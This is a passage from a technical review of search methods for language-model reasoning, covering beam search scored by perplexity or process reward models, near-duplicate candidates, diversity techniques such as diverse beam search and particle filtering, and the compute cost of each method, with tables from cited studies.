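To test the theory, Dalal and colleagues ran the same beam search with two scores on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. One score was the proposal model's perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns the text a higher average log-probability per token. The other was Math-Shepherd's process reward model (PRM), applied to the latest step.

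| Proposal model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | PRM, width 1 | PRM, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

At width 1 there is only one candidate per step and nothing to select, so the two width-1 columns differ only by chance. With perplexity, increasing the width to 4 did not help Qwen, and Llama dropped 5.4 points. With the PRM, the same increase improved all three models by 3.4 to 8.9 points, and more than half of each gain came from going from 1 to 2.

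The contrast between the scores is convincing, but the experiment hardly tests the formula. Dalal and colleagues didn't measure Δ or σ. They inferred from the results that the largest useful width was 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the PRM, so almost any outcome could have fit the formula. They also didn't observe the turning point that the theory implies for the PRM, because they tested no width above 4. At that width, a single run on one subject already took about a week on one graphics processor.

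The individual changes are also uncertain. If we treat the runs as independent, each gain with the PRM is about twice its standard error. The losses with perplexity are only 1.2 to 1.5 times their standard errors, so they could be due to chance.

### Noise alone doesn't make search worse

The derivation compares the average score of the correct candidate with the average best score among the wrong ones. But for the score to help, the search only has to pick the correct candidate more often than it would without it, and under Dalal and colleagues' assumptions it always does. All candidates' scores have the same kind of noise, and the correct one's is Δ higher before noise is added, so it is more likely than any other single candidate to get the highest score.

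When Δ/σ = 1, the limit is a pool of 2.6 candidates. In a pool of 16 at the same ratio, a single correct candidate has the highest score about 26% of the time, whereas a random pick would find it 6% of the time. If the search keeps the four highest-scoring candidates, the correct one is among them about 61% of the time, compared with 25% for four chosen at random.

Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that their limit is pessimistic, since a beam keeps several candidates and more than one may be correct. The second point undermines the idea of a limit, because widening the search normally adds correct candidates as well as wrong ones. Suppose each candidate is correct with probability 0.25, independently of the others, and Δ/σ is again 1. The highest-scoring of four candidates is then correct about 45% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 16 about 64%. Accuracy keeps rising because a larger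 pool has a higher top score and, with noise of this kind, a higher score always makes a candidate more likely to be correct.

A purely random score would do no harm, because a solution picked at random is as good as a single sample. Qwen's flat results with perplexity are consistent with a random score, but Llama's and Mistral's losses are not. If those losses are real, the score must have favoured wrong steps over right ones.

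Perplexity could easily favor bad steps, because a step that repeats the question or states something obvious is unsurprising to the model, and so is a common mistake. Dalal and colleagues ask whether noise makes the search choose fluent but unfaithful steps. But a consistent preference for fluent errors is a bias, and measuring the same score more precisely wouldn't remove it. Unequal noise could also cause losses. If wrong steps vary more in score than right ones, they will fill both the top and the bottom of the ranking.

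Dalal and colleagues' closer look at biology questions doesn't settle whether the scorer's errors come from bias or noise. In 25 cases where the single sample was right and the width-4 beam was wrong, the wrong solution consistently had the better score, often by a lot (−2.84 against −6.71 in one case). This is consistent with bias, but the beam's solution would also tend to score higher under noise, because it was selected for a high score at every step and the single sample was not. They also found that the top two candidates were less than 0.1 apart in 44% of selections, and read this as a sign of noise. However, they computed perplexity over the whole text, including the question, and two candidates that share most of their text will have similar scores anyway. A better test would be to group candidates by score and check whether accuracy falls among those with the highest scores.

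Reasoning models provide stronger evidence of bias. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested beam search scored by likelihood on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, using eight open models of 7 to 235 billion parameters. Accuracy fell sharply for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B once the beam width exceeded 2, and stayed flat or declined for GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B. Independent noise would not produce such a sharp fall, so for some of these models the most probable reasoning is evidently not the best.

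Likelihood can sometimes work as a score for prose. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) reports that a beam of width 64 ranked by likelihood raised a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model from 70.4% to 75.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Whether ranking by likelihood helps seems to depend on the model and the task. A small trial that compares widths 1 and 2, as Dalal and colleagues recommend, is an easy way to find out.

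### Rare errors with high scores

Reward over-optimisation occurs when a search optimises an imperfect score so far that the real results get worse. Dalal and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which best-of-N selection with an imperfect reward model reduced true quality once N passed a certain point.

A score can cause this even if it is accurate on almost everything. Suppose half of a model's solutions are correct and get a score of 0.9. Another 49% are wrong and get low scores. The last 1% contain an error that the PRM can't see, and get a score of 1. Best-of-N is then right when the sample includes a correct solution and none of the deceptive ones:

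| Samples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 92% |
| 64 | 53% |
| 256 | 8% |

More samples help at first because they are more likely to include a correct solution, but they eventually hurt because they almost certainly include one of the deceptive solutions. Testing the PRM on ordinary solutions would show about 99% accuracy and would not reveal this problem.

A theoretical bound on best-of-N has the same two parts. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, quote an earlier result for the regret, which is the average shortfall from the best possible answer. It is at most of the order of

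C · ln(1/ε) / N + √(N · ε²),

where 1/C is the probability that the model writes the best answer in a single attempt, and ε is the typical error of the reward model on the model's own outputs. The first term falls as N grows, while the second doubles whenever N quadruples. Because this is an upper bound, it allows for a decline in accuracy but doesn't prove that one will happen.

Beam search selects at every step, so a misleading score has more chances to cause an error. Joo and Klabjan analyse this by splitting the error of a PRM into a bias and random noise. A greedy search fails if a single hopeless partial solution outscores all those that could still lead to the right answer, whereas a beam of width w fails only if at least w hopeless ones do. In the earlier example with 16 candidates and Δ/σ = 1, keeping only the top candidate loses the correct one 74% of the time, and keeping four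 loses it 39% of the time. A wider beam therefore protects against errors in the score, provided that the errors are independent. If one flaw in the PRM inflates the scores of many similar partial solutions, they can fill the beam.

Joo and Klabjan compared PRM-guided beam search with best-of-N in 16 settings, using two small proposal models, four test sets, and budgets of 16 and 64 parallel solutions. With 16 solutions and a beam width of 4, beam search was better in one setting, worse in six and tied in one. With 64 solutions and a beam width of 16, it was better in four, worse in three and tied in one. Many of the differences are tiny, but they fit the idea that a wider beam tolerates more scoring errors.

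They also measured the effect of noise by adding random numbers to the PRM's scores on 100 problems. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raised the accuracy of beam search from 71% to 73%, a difference too small to be meaningful on 100 problems. A standard deviation of 1 lowered accuracy to about 62%, and a standard deviation of 3 lowered it to about 59%. Noise clearly makes a score less informative, but a thirtyfold increase in noise, from 0.1 to 3, lowered accuracy by only about 14 points.

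A better score helps more in a larger search. In the beam searches of *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, the best-trained PRM had a larger advantage when the model proposed more continuations per partial solution, at least with the larger of two PRM sizes. The weakest PRM's results also varied more as the number of continuations changed.

### Scores for unfinished solutions

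A score that works well on finished solutions may be much less reliable on partial ones. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compares several search methods on 23 mathematics datasets, from primary-school problems to olympiad questions. All the methods used the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen model for proposals and the PRM its developers had trained for it.

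| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 complete solutions | 72.7% | 82 million |
| Majority vote among the same 8 | 71.4% | 82 million |
| Greedy search, 6 proposals per step | 71.6% | 56 million |
| Greedy search, 20 proposals per step | 71.2% | 187 million |
| Beam search, width 4, 6 proposals per state | 71.9% | 210 million |
| Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) | 71.2% | 894 million |
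| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 652 million |

None of the tree searches beat best-of-8, although most of them generated far more text. The differences between best-of-8, beam search and MCTS were not statistically significant. MCTS's lower average comes from one dataset of multiple-choice science questions, where it scored 31.7%, compared with 74.0% for best-of-8. Cinquin and colleagues don't explain this result. On the other 22 datasets, MCTS averaged 73.0%, compared with 72.6% for best-of-8.

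Best-first search collapsed because it reached a final answer on only 53% of the problems, rather than because of bad rankings at each step. It compares partial solutions of different lengths, so if scores tend to fall as a solution gets longer, it will keep going back to short ones. Beam search avoids this by comparing only partial solutions at the same level.

At least one of the eight complete solutions was correct on 79.8% of the problems, about seven points above the accuracy of the solutions chosen by the PRM. More proposals didn't help greedy search either. If the PRM gave the best next step the highest score, choosing among 20 proposals should work better than choosing among six, unless the extra proposals are rarely better.

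Cinquin and colleagues also measured the correlation between the PRM's scores and whether the final answer was correct. It was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. The correlation was higher on the two datasets that had supplied the PRM's training problems than on the others.

They conclude that the PRM becomes less reliable further from the end. The fall in correlation is weak evidence for that, because it would happen even with a perfect value function. Suppose that, early on, half of the partial solutions have a true success rate of 60% and the other half 40%. A score that gave these exact rates would have a correlation of only 0.2 with the outcome, because the rest of the solution hasn't been written yet. For finished solutions, a perfect score would have a correlation of 1, so the PRM's 0.5 there is a clearer shortcoming. Whatever the cause, early scores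 contain less information about which solutions will succeed, and a beam search can't reverse its early pruning decisions.

These correlations also allow a rough check of Dalal and colleagues' limit. If half of the solutions are correct, correlations of 0.5 and 0.37 correspond to Δ/σ values of about 1.15 and 0.8. The formula then gives largest useful pools of 2.9 and 2.4, too small for any beam wider than 1. Yet choosing among eight complete solutions with this PRM was significantly better than a majority vote, and the width-4 beam did no worse than greedy search, so scores much weaker than the formula requires can evidently be useful.

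The study tested one proposal model and one PRM, with small budgets. Cinquin and colleagues expect other PRMs with the same weaknesses to do as badly. Value-guided search did better than voting on harder problems, so the result may not hold for every learned score.

### Errors that build up

The number of pruning decisions matters as well as their accuracy. Joo and Klabjan show that the probabilities of keeping a usable partial solution at each step multiply together. If that probability is 0.98 at every step, the chance that the beam still has a usable partial solution is 0.67 after 20 steps and 0.36 after 50. Best-of-N applies its score once, at the end, when the score is most reliable. A beam search therefore needs either a better score or fewer decisions. This may be why value-guided search worked best with long blocks of text between pruning decisions.

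Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, study how small errors in a value function grow with length. In one example, the value function is exactly right but one step late, so a partial solution's score ignores its latest step. This score can't help a search choose among continuations of the same partial solution, because they all get the same number. One step later, the scores would show which choice was a mistake.

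Their algorithm, VGB, addresses this problem by backtracking. At each point in the tree, it randomly either adds a step or deletes the last one, with probabilities that depend on the proposal model and the value estimates. They prove that for a broad class of errors, the quality of its output doesn't deteriorate as the solution gets longer. A beam can get some of this benefit without backtracking if it is wide enough to keep both a good and a bad continuation for one more level, because a later score can still separate them.

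Rohatgi and colleagues point out that a search that tries to maximise the reward can do badly even with exact values. For example, a search might have to choose between partial solution A, which always earns 0.6 of the marks, and B, which earns full marks half the time and nothing otherwise. Their exact average values are 0.6 and 0.5, so a beam of width 1 keeps A. But if the search can finish B several times and recognise the best result, it should keep B.

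### What an exact checker changes

He and colleagues prove a bound for beam search that separates two ways of failing. In their version, the search ranks partial solutions by log-probability, which it estimates by sampling, and a reward model chooses among the complete solutions at the end. The regret is then at most the sum of two parts:

- the search error, which is the probability that the search discards the right solution along the way
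- the reward-model error, which covers the risk that the right solution reaches the end and the reward model prefers a wrong one.

A wider beam reduces only the search error. More precisely, it reduces the part that comes from pruning, which is at most

(2C/K) · exp(−κ²N / 48C),

where K is the beam width, N is the number of samples per state, and 1/C is the probability of the least likely step in the right solution. The constant κ measures how far the right partial solution leads its rivals in average log-probability. Doubling the width halves this bound, and more samples shrink it exponentially. Neither affects the reward-model error, and He and colleagues prove that in some cases this error is unavoidable.

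An exact checker, such as Lean or a geometry deduction engine, removes the reward-model error because it accepts only correct solutions. In the example with the deceptive 1%, the checker would reject the deceptive solutions, and accuracy would rise towards 100% with more samples instead of falling to 8%. This largely explains why log-probability works as a score in geometry and Lean, although it often fails in prose. The empty translation, the fluent error and the copied sentence are harmful because they are returned as the final output, and a checker would reject each of them.

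The search error remains, and the bound on it holds only if κ is positive, meaning that the right partial solution is more probable than every rival at every level. The problem with first steps A, B and C from the start of this reference doesn't meet this condition, because its only useful step is the least probable one. He and colleagues show that without the condition, a beam of width 1 can lose the right solution at least three times in four, however many samples it takes. More samples only make the estimate of log-probability more precise, and log-probability is the wrong score for such problems.

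With an exact checker, a wider beam can even miss a proof that a narrower one finds. Suppose step A has probability 0.5 and step B has probability 0.4. The best continuation of A, called A1, has probability 0.3, and B has two continuations with probability 0.5 each. The paths then have these probabilities:

- A1: 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15
- B1: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20
- B2: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20

A beam of width 1 keeps A, then A1. A beam of width 2 keeps A and B, but then drops A1 because both continuations of B score higher. If the proof lies beyond A1, only the narrow beam finds it. In translation, copies of the source sentence crowd out good translations in the same way, because their start is improbable but their later steps are very probable. Running beams of different widths in parallel, as AlphaGeometry2 does, protects against such cases.

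The harm from the remaining error depends on how often the search uses the score to choose between branches. AlphaGeometry's original search seldom does this, but a long proof in Lean requires many more such choices. This favours best-first search, as in BFS-Prover, where a misleading score delays the right branch rather than eliminating it. The prover fails only if its budget runs out before it reaches that branch.

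## Why beams fill with near-duplicates, and what restores variety

If the beam holds 100 versions of one approach and that approach is wrong, all 100 fail. Even an accurate score can't help, because the beam contains no other approach to select.

### How one parent takes over the beam

Suppose a beam of width 4 holds partial solutions P, Q, R and S, with probabilities 0.40, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03, and ranks them by log-probability. The model gives P's four most likely next steps probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, so the extended solutions have probabilities of 0.12, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.06. No continuation of Q, R or S can exceed 0.05, even if the model gives the next step a probability of 1. P's continuations therefore take all four places, and the beam drops Q, R and S after one step.

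The survivors may also differ only in wording. In the baker's problem, P might be the statement that there are 48 rolls, and its continuations might be "48 − 30 = 18", "18 rolls are left", "after selling 30, the baker has 18" and "that leaves 18 rolls". The search counts these as four candidates, although they all express the same idea. *Diverse Beam Search* (Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) describes the same pattern in text generation, where most finished texts share one high-scoring beginning and differ only in small details.

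A beam can fill with near-duplicates even when the value function is perfect. Rohatgi and colleagues construct an example in which a solution is a string of binary digits and the proposal model picks each digit at random. Suppose the string has 20 digits. Any string that starts with 1 earns a reward of 2^−9, or about 0.002. A string that starts with 0 earns 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and nothing otherwise. Over the first ten digits, a partial string starting with 1 leads to an average reward of about 0.002, and one starting with 0 leads to half that. There are 512 ten-digit strings that start with 1, so any beam of width 512 or less fills up with them and drops every string that could earn the reward of 1. With 40 digits, the width would have to exceed 524,288 to keep any of those strings.

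Sampling complete strings with probability proportional to their reward would earn the full reward at least a third of the time, regardless of string length. Rohatgi and colleagues note that beam search does better on some other problems, so sampling isn't always the better choice.

### Wider beams add little variety

A wider beam tends to fill its extra places with more near-duplicates. Xu, Jonnalagadda and Durrett (2021), in *Massive-scale Decoding for Text Generation using Lattices*, tested widths of 16, 32, 64 and 128 on summaries of news articles, and the number of new word pairs in the output rose only slightly from the narrowest beam to the widest. They also measured how much the summaries in one set overlapped, on a scale where 100 means identical. Beam search scored 87, and random sampling scored between 50 and 57.

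AlphaGeometry2 reached a similar limit in geometry. Chervonyi and colleagues found that a single beam did best with a width of 128 and 32 samples per state, and that larger values solved no more problems. The engine would have accepted any useful construction, so the extra candidates evidently didn't include the ones the unsolved problems needed.

The most direct measurements for written reasoning come from Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*. They ran a beam of width 20 on GSM8K, using a Llama model with eight billion parameters to generate 20 continuations per state and a learned reward to score them. To compare continuations of the same state, they converted each one into a vector representing its meaning and measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Most pairs scored above 0.95.

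That figure alone is weak evidence, because two texts about the same baker and rolls will look alike even if their reasoning differs. The stronger evidence is that states with more similar continuations led to fewer distinct final answers, with an average rank correlation of about −0.5. Some of this agreement is harmless, because the model solves most GSM8K problems, so many of the matching answers must be correct.

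Huang and colleagues use the redundancy to save compute. When the candidate steps from a state are unusually similar, their method keeps only the best two and later samples two continuations of each instead of four. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a PRM, this cut token use on MATH-500 by 23%, while accuracy barely changed (from 86.3% to 86.0%). But the method doesn't restore variety, and it could make a rare step harder to find. If the right step has a probability of 5% and the usual ones are nearly identical, the state looks redundant. Sampling two continuations instead of four then lowers the chance of seeing the right step from 19% to 10%.

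### The right temperature

Variety has to start with the proposals, and the simplest way to control it is the sampling temperature T. The model raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. A low temperature favours the most likely tokens more strongly, and a high one makes the probabilities more equal. At T = 0, the model always picks the most likely token, so every sample is the same.

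Chervonyi and colleagues tested this on 26 Olympiad problems that need auxiliary constructions. Without a search tree, AlphaGeometry2's models solved two problems with a single output at temperature 0 and nine with 32 samples at temperature 1.0. The 26 appear to be the problems that the full system solves and the engine alone doesn't. If so, the single-beam score of 38 out of 50 includes 22 of them. Varied proposals then account for seven more problems and the tree for another 13.

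Temperatures below 1.0 produced too many repeated constructions, while higher ones produced more and more statements that broke the rules of the formal language. To see why lowering and raising the temperature both hurt, suppose a model chooses among three kinds of construction with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the third kind helps. The model then writes ten more tokens. At each step, the only valid token has a probability of 0.99, and 100 invalid tokens share the remaining 0.01 equally.

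At temperature 1, a set of 32 samples has a 95% chance of containing a valid construction of the third kind. At 0.5, the chance falls to about 50% because the model samples that kind only 2% of the time. At 1.5, the model samples the third kind more often, but the chance is again about 50% because the many invalid tokens also gain probability and only 14% of the constructions are valid.

### Penalising similarity

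Temperature changes the proposals but not how the search chooses among them. Diverse beam search, the method that Vijayakumar and colleagues proposed, divides the K places among G groups. Each group runs a small beam of its own, and at every level the groups choose in turn. Group g extends its own states and keeps the K/G results y with the highest

log p(y) + λ · Σ_{h<g} Δ(y, Y_h).

Y_h is the set that group h has just chosen, Δ measures how different y is from that set, and λ weights that difference. In one simple version, Δ is the negative of the number of times group h has chosen the same token at the same position.

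In the earlier example, the first steps A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If each step is one token and diverse beam search uses three groups of one state each with λ = 1, the first group picks A. The second picks B, because A's score has dropped from −0.69 to −1.69 and B's is −1.20. The third picks C, whose score of −1.61 is now the highest. At the next level, an ordinary beam of width 3 that ranked before checking would keep continuations of A and B and drop those of C. In diverse beam search, the third group extends only C, so continuations from the other groups can't displace it.

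The result depends on λ. At 0.5, the second group also picks A, though narrowly, the third picks B, and C is lost. If λ is too large, the penalty overrides the model and the text becomes ungrammatical. Vijayakumar and colleagues found that values from 0.2 to 0.8 worked for most of their tasks, such as image captioning and translation. When Xu and colleagues tried the method on summaries, variety grew with the beam width but quality fell substantially, perhaps partly because they used a penalty of 1.5.

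Splitting the beam into groups also makes the search around the best candidate less thorough. The first group has no penalty, so it matches an ordinary beam of width K/G, but no group searches as thoroughly as a single beam of width K. A penalty on repeated words also easily misses reasoning steps that say the same thing in different words, so Δ would have to compare meanings, for example with the kind of similarity score that Huang and colleagues used.

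### Drawing the survivors at random

Another approach is to choose the survivors partly by chance. Stochastic beam search adds Gumbel noise to log-probabilities, as ReSCALE does, but to those of complete solutions instead of single lines. It therefore samples K different solutions, without replacement, and doesn't have to list every possible solution first. A partial solution's noisy score is the highest among its completions. The search can draw that maximum directly, then work down one level at a time, drawing scores for the continuations so that the highest equals the score of the partial solution they extend.

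In the example with A, B and C, there are six two-step paths, and the correct one has probability 0.10. An ordinary beam of width 2 never finds it. Two independent samples find it 19% of the time, and stochastic beam search with width 2 finds it 21% of the time. The advantage grows with width because stochastic beam search never draws the same path twice. At width 6 it always finds the correct path, compared with 47% of the time for six independent samples. But drawing without replacement only rules out exact repeats, so four wordings of "18 rolls are left" still count as four solutions.

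Particle methods apply a similar idea to whole reasoning steps and a learned score. Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *Rollout Roulette*, start with N partial solutions, called particles. In each round, the model adds a step to every particle and a PRM scores the results. The search then draws N survivors with replacement, giving particle i the probability

exp(r_i) / Σ_j exp(r_j),

where r_i is its score. For four particles with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the probabilities are 33%, 25%, 22% and 20%. A beam that kept two would always drop the weakest, but here it has a 59% chance of surviving.

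With 64 generations per problem and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, Puri and colleagues' method solved 74.4% of MATH-500. DVTS, which splits a beam search into independent subtrees to keep it varied, solved 65.7%. The gap was much smaller with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics, where their method solved 87.0% and DVTS solved 85.4%. Puri and colleagues didn't test ordinary beam search, partly because earlier work had found DVTS better at larger budgets.

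Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared particle filtering with beam search in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, using two Qwen models and four sets of 128 problems. Particle filtering did better in four of the eight cases, worse in three and the same in one, so choosing survivors at random is not enough by itself to beat beam search consistently.

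Particles can also collapse onto one parent, though more slowly than a beam does. If one line of reasoning scores 0.5 higher than another in each of ten rounds, it will have, on average, e^5, or about 150, times as many descendants. Even when all the scores are equal, independent draws eliminate about 37% of a large set of particles by chance in every round. Giannone and colleagues avoid most of this random loss with systematic resampling, which makes one random draw and takes the survivors at even intervals from there, so a particle with at least an average share of the probability always survives.

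They blame the rest of the collapse on PRMs that are too confident early on. On a sample of MATH-500 problems, their PRM gave partial solutions of 1,000 tokens higher scores than the later success rate justified. To detect a collapse, they calculate the effective sample size,

ESS = 1 / Σ w_i²,

where w_i is the probability of drawing particle i. Four equal particles have an ESS of 4. If one has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the ESS is only 1.06. When the ESS falls to half the number of particles or less during the first half of the search, the method draws from a flatter distribution, with temperature

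(N / ESS) · (1 − t/T),

where t is the current step and T is here the total number of steps. Near the start, this lowers the dominant particle's probability from 0.97 to about 0.53 and raises each of the others to about 0.16.

On AIME 2025 with the seven-billion-parameter model, this change raised accuracy, averaged over budgets of 2 to 32 particles, from 19.8% to 25.1%. Beam search averaged 16.2%. On AIME 2024, the change made little difference for the same model, which averaged 21.0% with it and 21.6% without it. Giannone and colleagues report that the advantage shrinks as the number of particles grows.

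### Different openings and merged states

Vijayakumar and colleagues observed that the first few words of a text strongly affect how varied the results are. A search can therefore force variety by fixing those words. One of AlphaGeometry2's parallel beams does this to try each kind of construction equally often. In the system's formal language, a construction starts with the name of the new point and a relation, such as equal lengths. The search supplies this opening, and the model writes the rest.

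This takes almost no extra computation and keeps the syntax intact, but it ignores what the model has learned about which relation is likely to help. If the model would put the right relation first 70% of the time, an even split among four relations reduces that relation's share to 25%. AlphaGeometry2 limits this harm by running ordinary beams alongside this one. The method also needs a language in which the opening determines the kind of step, because two English sentences with different first words may contain the same idea.

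A search can remove duplicates directly by merging identical states. In the Game of 24 with 4, 9, 10 and 13, the player can compute 13 − 9 and 10 − 4 in either order. Both routes leave 4 and 6, so the search can safely keep one and give the other's place in the beam to a different candidate. Lean makes merging equally safe for formal proofs, as in AlphaProof.

Prose has no such test, so Xu and colleagues merged two partial summaries if they ended in the same few words and had similar lengths. When the last four words matched, the model's most likely next four tokens were the same for both texts in 71% of the merges they checked. The method stored thousands of summaries per article in one network of shared paths. The best of them were much closer to the human summary than the best from beam search, but their average quality was lower.

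A wrong merge would do more harm in mathematics. Two solutions may both end with "so x = 4", one of them by assuming that x is even. If the search merges them, it could use that conclusion in an argument where it doesn't hold. Huang and colleagues mention two reasoning methods, FETCH and EquivPruner, that train extra models to recognise equivalent steps. This takes more compute, and the models may not work on a new subject.

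### Searching over plans

These methods all vary the steps of a solution, whereas PlanSearch varies the idea behind it. In *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024) developed PlanSearch for programming after an experiment on 75 competition problems. They had GPT-4o-mini write five sketches of a solution to each problem, then 25 programs from each sketch. For a given sketch, the success rate was usually close to either 0% or 100%. Writing more programs from a bad sketch is therefore mostly wasted effort, as is extending a bad parent in a beam.

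PlanSearch works as follows:

1. Ask the model for several observations about the problem, typically three to six.
2. Form every set of at most two observations, including the empty set. Four observations give 11 sets.
3. For each set, ask the model for new observations that build on it, and combine these in the same way.
4. Turn each resulting set into a plan in ordinary language. Then tell the model that the plan is wrong and ask for another.
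5. Translate every plan into pseudocode and then into Python.

Many of the observations may be false, but their purpose is to push the model towards ideas it wouldn't otherwise try. The procedure usually produces 300 to 400 programs per problem. The table shows results on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems, where a problem counts as solved if any attempt passes all its tests.

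| Model | One attempt | 200 ordinary samples | 200 PlanSearch attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0% | 53.3% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o | 41.3% | 60.6% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41.4% | 53.2% | 70.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3% | 55.6% | 77.0% |
| o1-mini | 69.5% | 90.8% | 91.3% |

For the first four models, PlanSearch adds 12 to 21 points over ordinary sampling. For o1-mini, the only reasoning model in the table, it adds half a point. Models that explore several approaches within one answer may benefit less from an outside program that varies their ideas, though o1-mini also had less room to improve.

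To measure variety, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare pairs of programs and judge whether they used the same idea. The diversity score is the share of pairs that differ. Across models and methods, this score closely predicted the relative gain from making 200 attempts instead of one. Part of the link may be arithmetic, because varied proposals often make a single attempt less successful, and a lower starting score makes the relative gain larger for the same final score. But PlanSearch also reached higher final scores, which a lower starting score can't explain.

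Wang and colleagues suspect that models produce little variety partly because developers train them to give one good answer. In their tests, the base version of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite did much worse than the instruction-trained version with a single attempt, but better when both had many attempts. They saw this reversal in many, but not all, of the models they tested.

Reinforcement learning could narrow proposals in the same way. R1-Zero's training samples a group of 16 answers per problem, so a correct method that the model uses 2% of the time would appear in only 28% of groups. In the other groups, training can reinforce only the more common methods. BFS-Prover-V2's stagnation after many rounds of training is a similar case.

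### When variety pays

Suppose one model always solves the same 40% of problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 20% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. With ten attempts per problem, the first model still solves 40%, but the second produces at least one correct answer for 89%. The second model is therefore far better if a checker can recognise correct answers. If the system has to pick one of the ten answers at random, the second model solves only 20%. To match the first model, the system must pick a correct answer for about 45% of the problems where it has one.

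PlanSearch has this trade-off. It lowered the success rate of a single attempt for several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which performed best with PlanSearch when given 200 attempts. Competition problems come with a few public tests, and discarding programs that failed them was enough to reverse the loss. With this filter, Claude reached 77.1% with 20 submissions, about the same as with 200 unfiltered ones. In geometry, the deduction engine is an even stronger filter, which is why randomly chosen constructions can also work well there.

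In written mathematics, usually only a learned score is available to guide the search, so the benefit of a larger pool depends on the score's quality. *Linking Process to Outcome* reports that its reward model's lead over weaker ones grew as the number of samples in a beam search rose from 4 to 100. If the score consistently ranks the usual wrong approach above an unusual correct one, the search will discard the correct one however often the model proposes it. Giannone and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for their particle method, which can compensate for overconfident scores but not for consistently wrong ones.

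## What each method solves for the same compute

A method may solve more problems than another only because it used more compute. Counting the proposals each search makes is a useful first step in comparing methods, but the count omits several large uses of compute.

### The cost of a beam

On the first level, beam search generates b proposals. On each later level, it generates b more for every state it has kept. If n_i is the number of proposals on level i and K is the beam width, then

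n₁ = b and n_{i+1} = b × min(K, n_i).

A search of depth D makes n₁ + n₂ + … + n_D proposals. Once the beam is full, each further level adds K × b proposals.

For AlphaGeometry2, with 32 proposals per state and a depth of 4, a beam of width 128 makes at most

32 + 1,024 + 4,096 + 4,096 = 9,248

proposals. At width 512, the last two levels have 16,384 proposals each, and the total is 33,824. The real numbers are lower, because the model repeats itself and writes some invalid constructions, and the search stops when it finds a proof.

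The engine runs once after each valid proposal. Chervonyi and colleagues measured an average of 3.4 seconds per run for the new engine. At that speed, 9,248 runs take about nine hours one after another on one machine, and 33,824 take about 32 hours. With the first AlphaGeometry's engine, at about 1,180 seconds per run, even the 9,248 runs would take four months. The faster engine saves far more time than a narrower beam does.

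### Diminishing returns in geometry

Trinh and colleagues reduced the width and depth of AlphaGeometry's search separately. The formula gives the largest number of proposals each version could make.

| Search | Maximum proposals | Solved, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| None (engine alone) | 0 | 14 |
| Width 512, depth 2 | 1,056 | 21 |
| Width 8, depth 16 | 3,872 | 21 |
| Width 512, depth 16 | 230,432 | 25 |

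The first 1,056 proposals let the search solve seven more problems, about one for every 150 proposals, while the other 229,376 add only four, about one for every 57,000. On this test, making the beam 64 times narrower reduced the number of problems solved by as much as training on only a fifth of the data.

AlphaGeometry2 reaches a plateau sooner. Its best single beam had a width of 128. Chervonyi and colleagues had started with a width of 512, which makes 3.7 times as many proposals for the same score. The full system solved four more problems, so the plateau isn't the limit of what the engine can prove. AlphaProof's search in Lean also had diminishing returns.

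### Costs that the count leaves out

A language model stores intermediate results for the text it has processed so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. Each branch in the beam needs memory for these results, although branches with the same beginning can share part of it. Memory can therefore limit a search. Trinh and colleagues used 32 proposals per state because that was the largest batch that fitted on one of their graphics processors.

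In written reasoning, the search also has to pay for its scores. By a common rule of thumb, running a model with P parameters takes 2P arithmetic operations per token. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, use this rule to estimate the cost of a search guided by a process reward model (PRM). For a beam search over L steps of T tokens each, their estimate is

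2 · K · b · L · (T · P_g + α · P_v),

where P_g and P_v are the sizes of the proposal model and the PRM, and α is the number of tokens charged for each score.

Chen and colleagues set α to 1, as if the PRM read a single token each time it scored a step. Their published totals imply steps of about 40 tokens, so with a 7-billion-parameter proposal model and a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, scoring adds only 0.5% to the compute used for generation. But a PRM has to read the whole new step, which makes α about 40 and raises the added compute to 21%. If it also rereads all the earlier steps each time, a 12-step search takes 2.4 times as much compute as generating the text alone. In best-of-N, the PRM reads each solution only once, so scoring still adds 21%.

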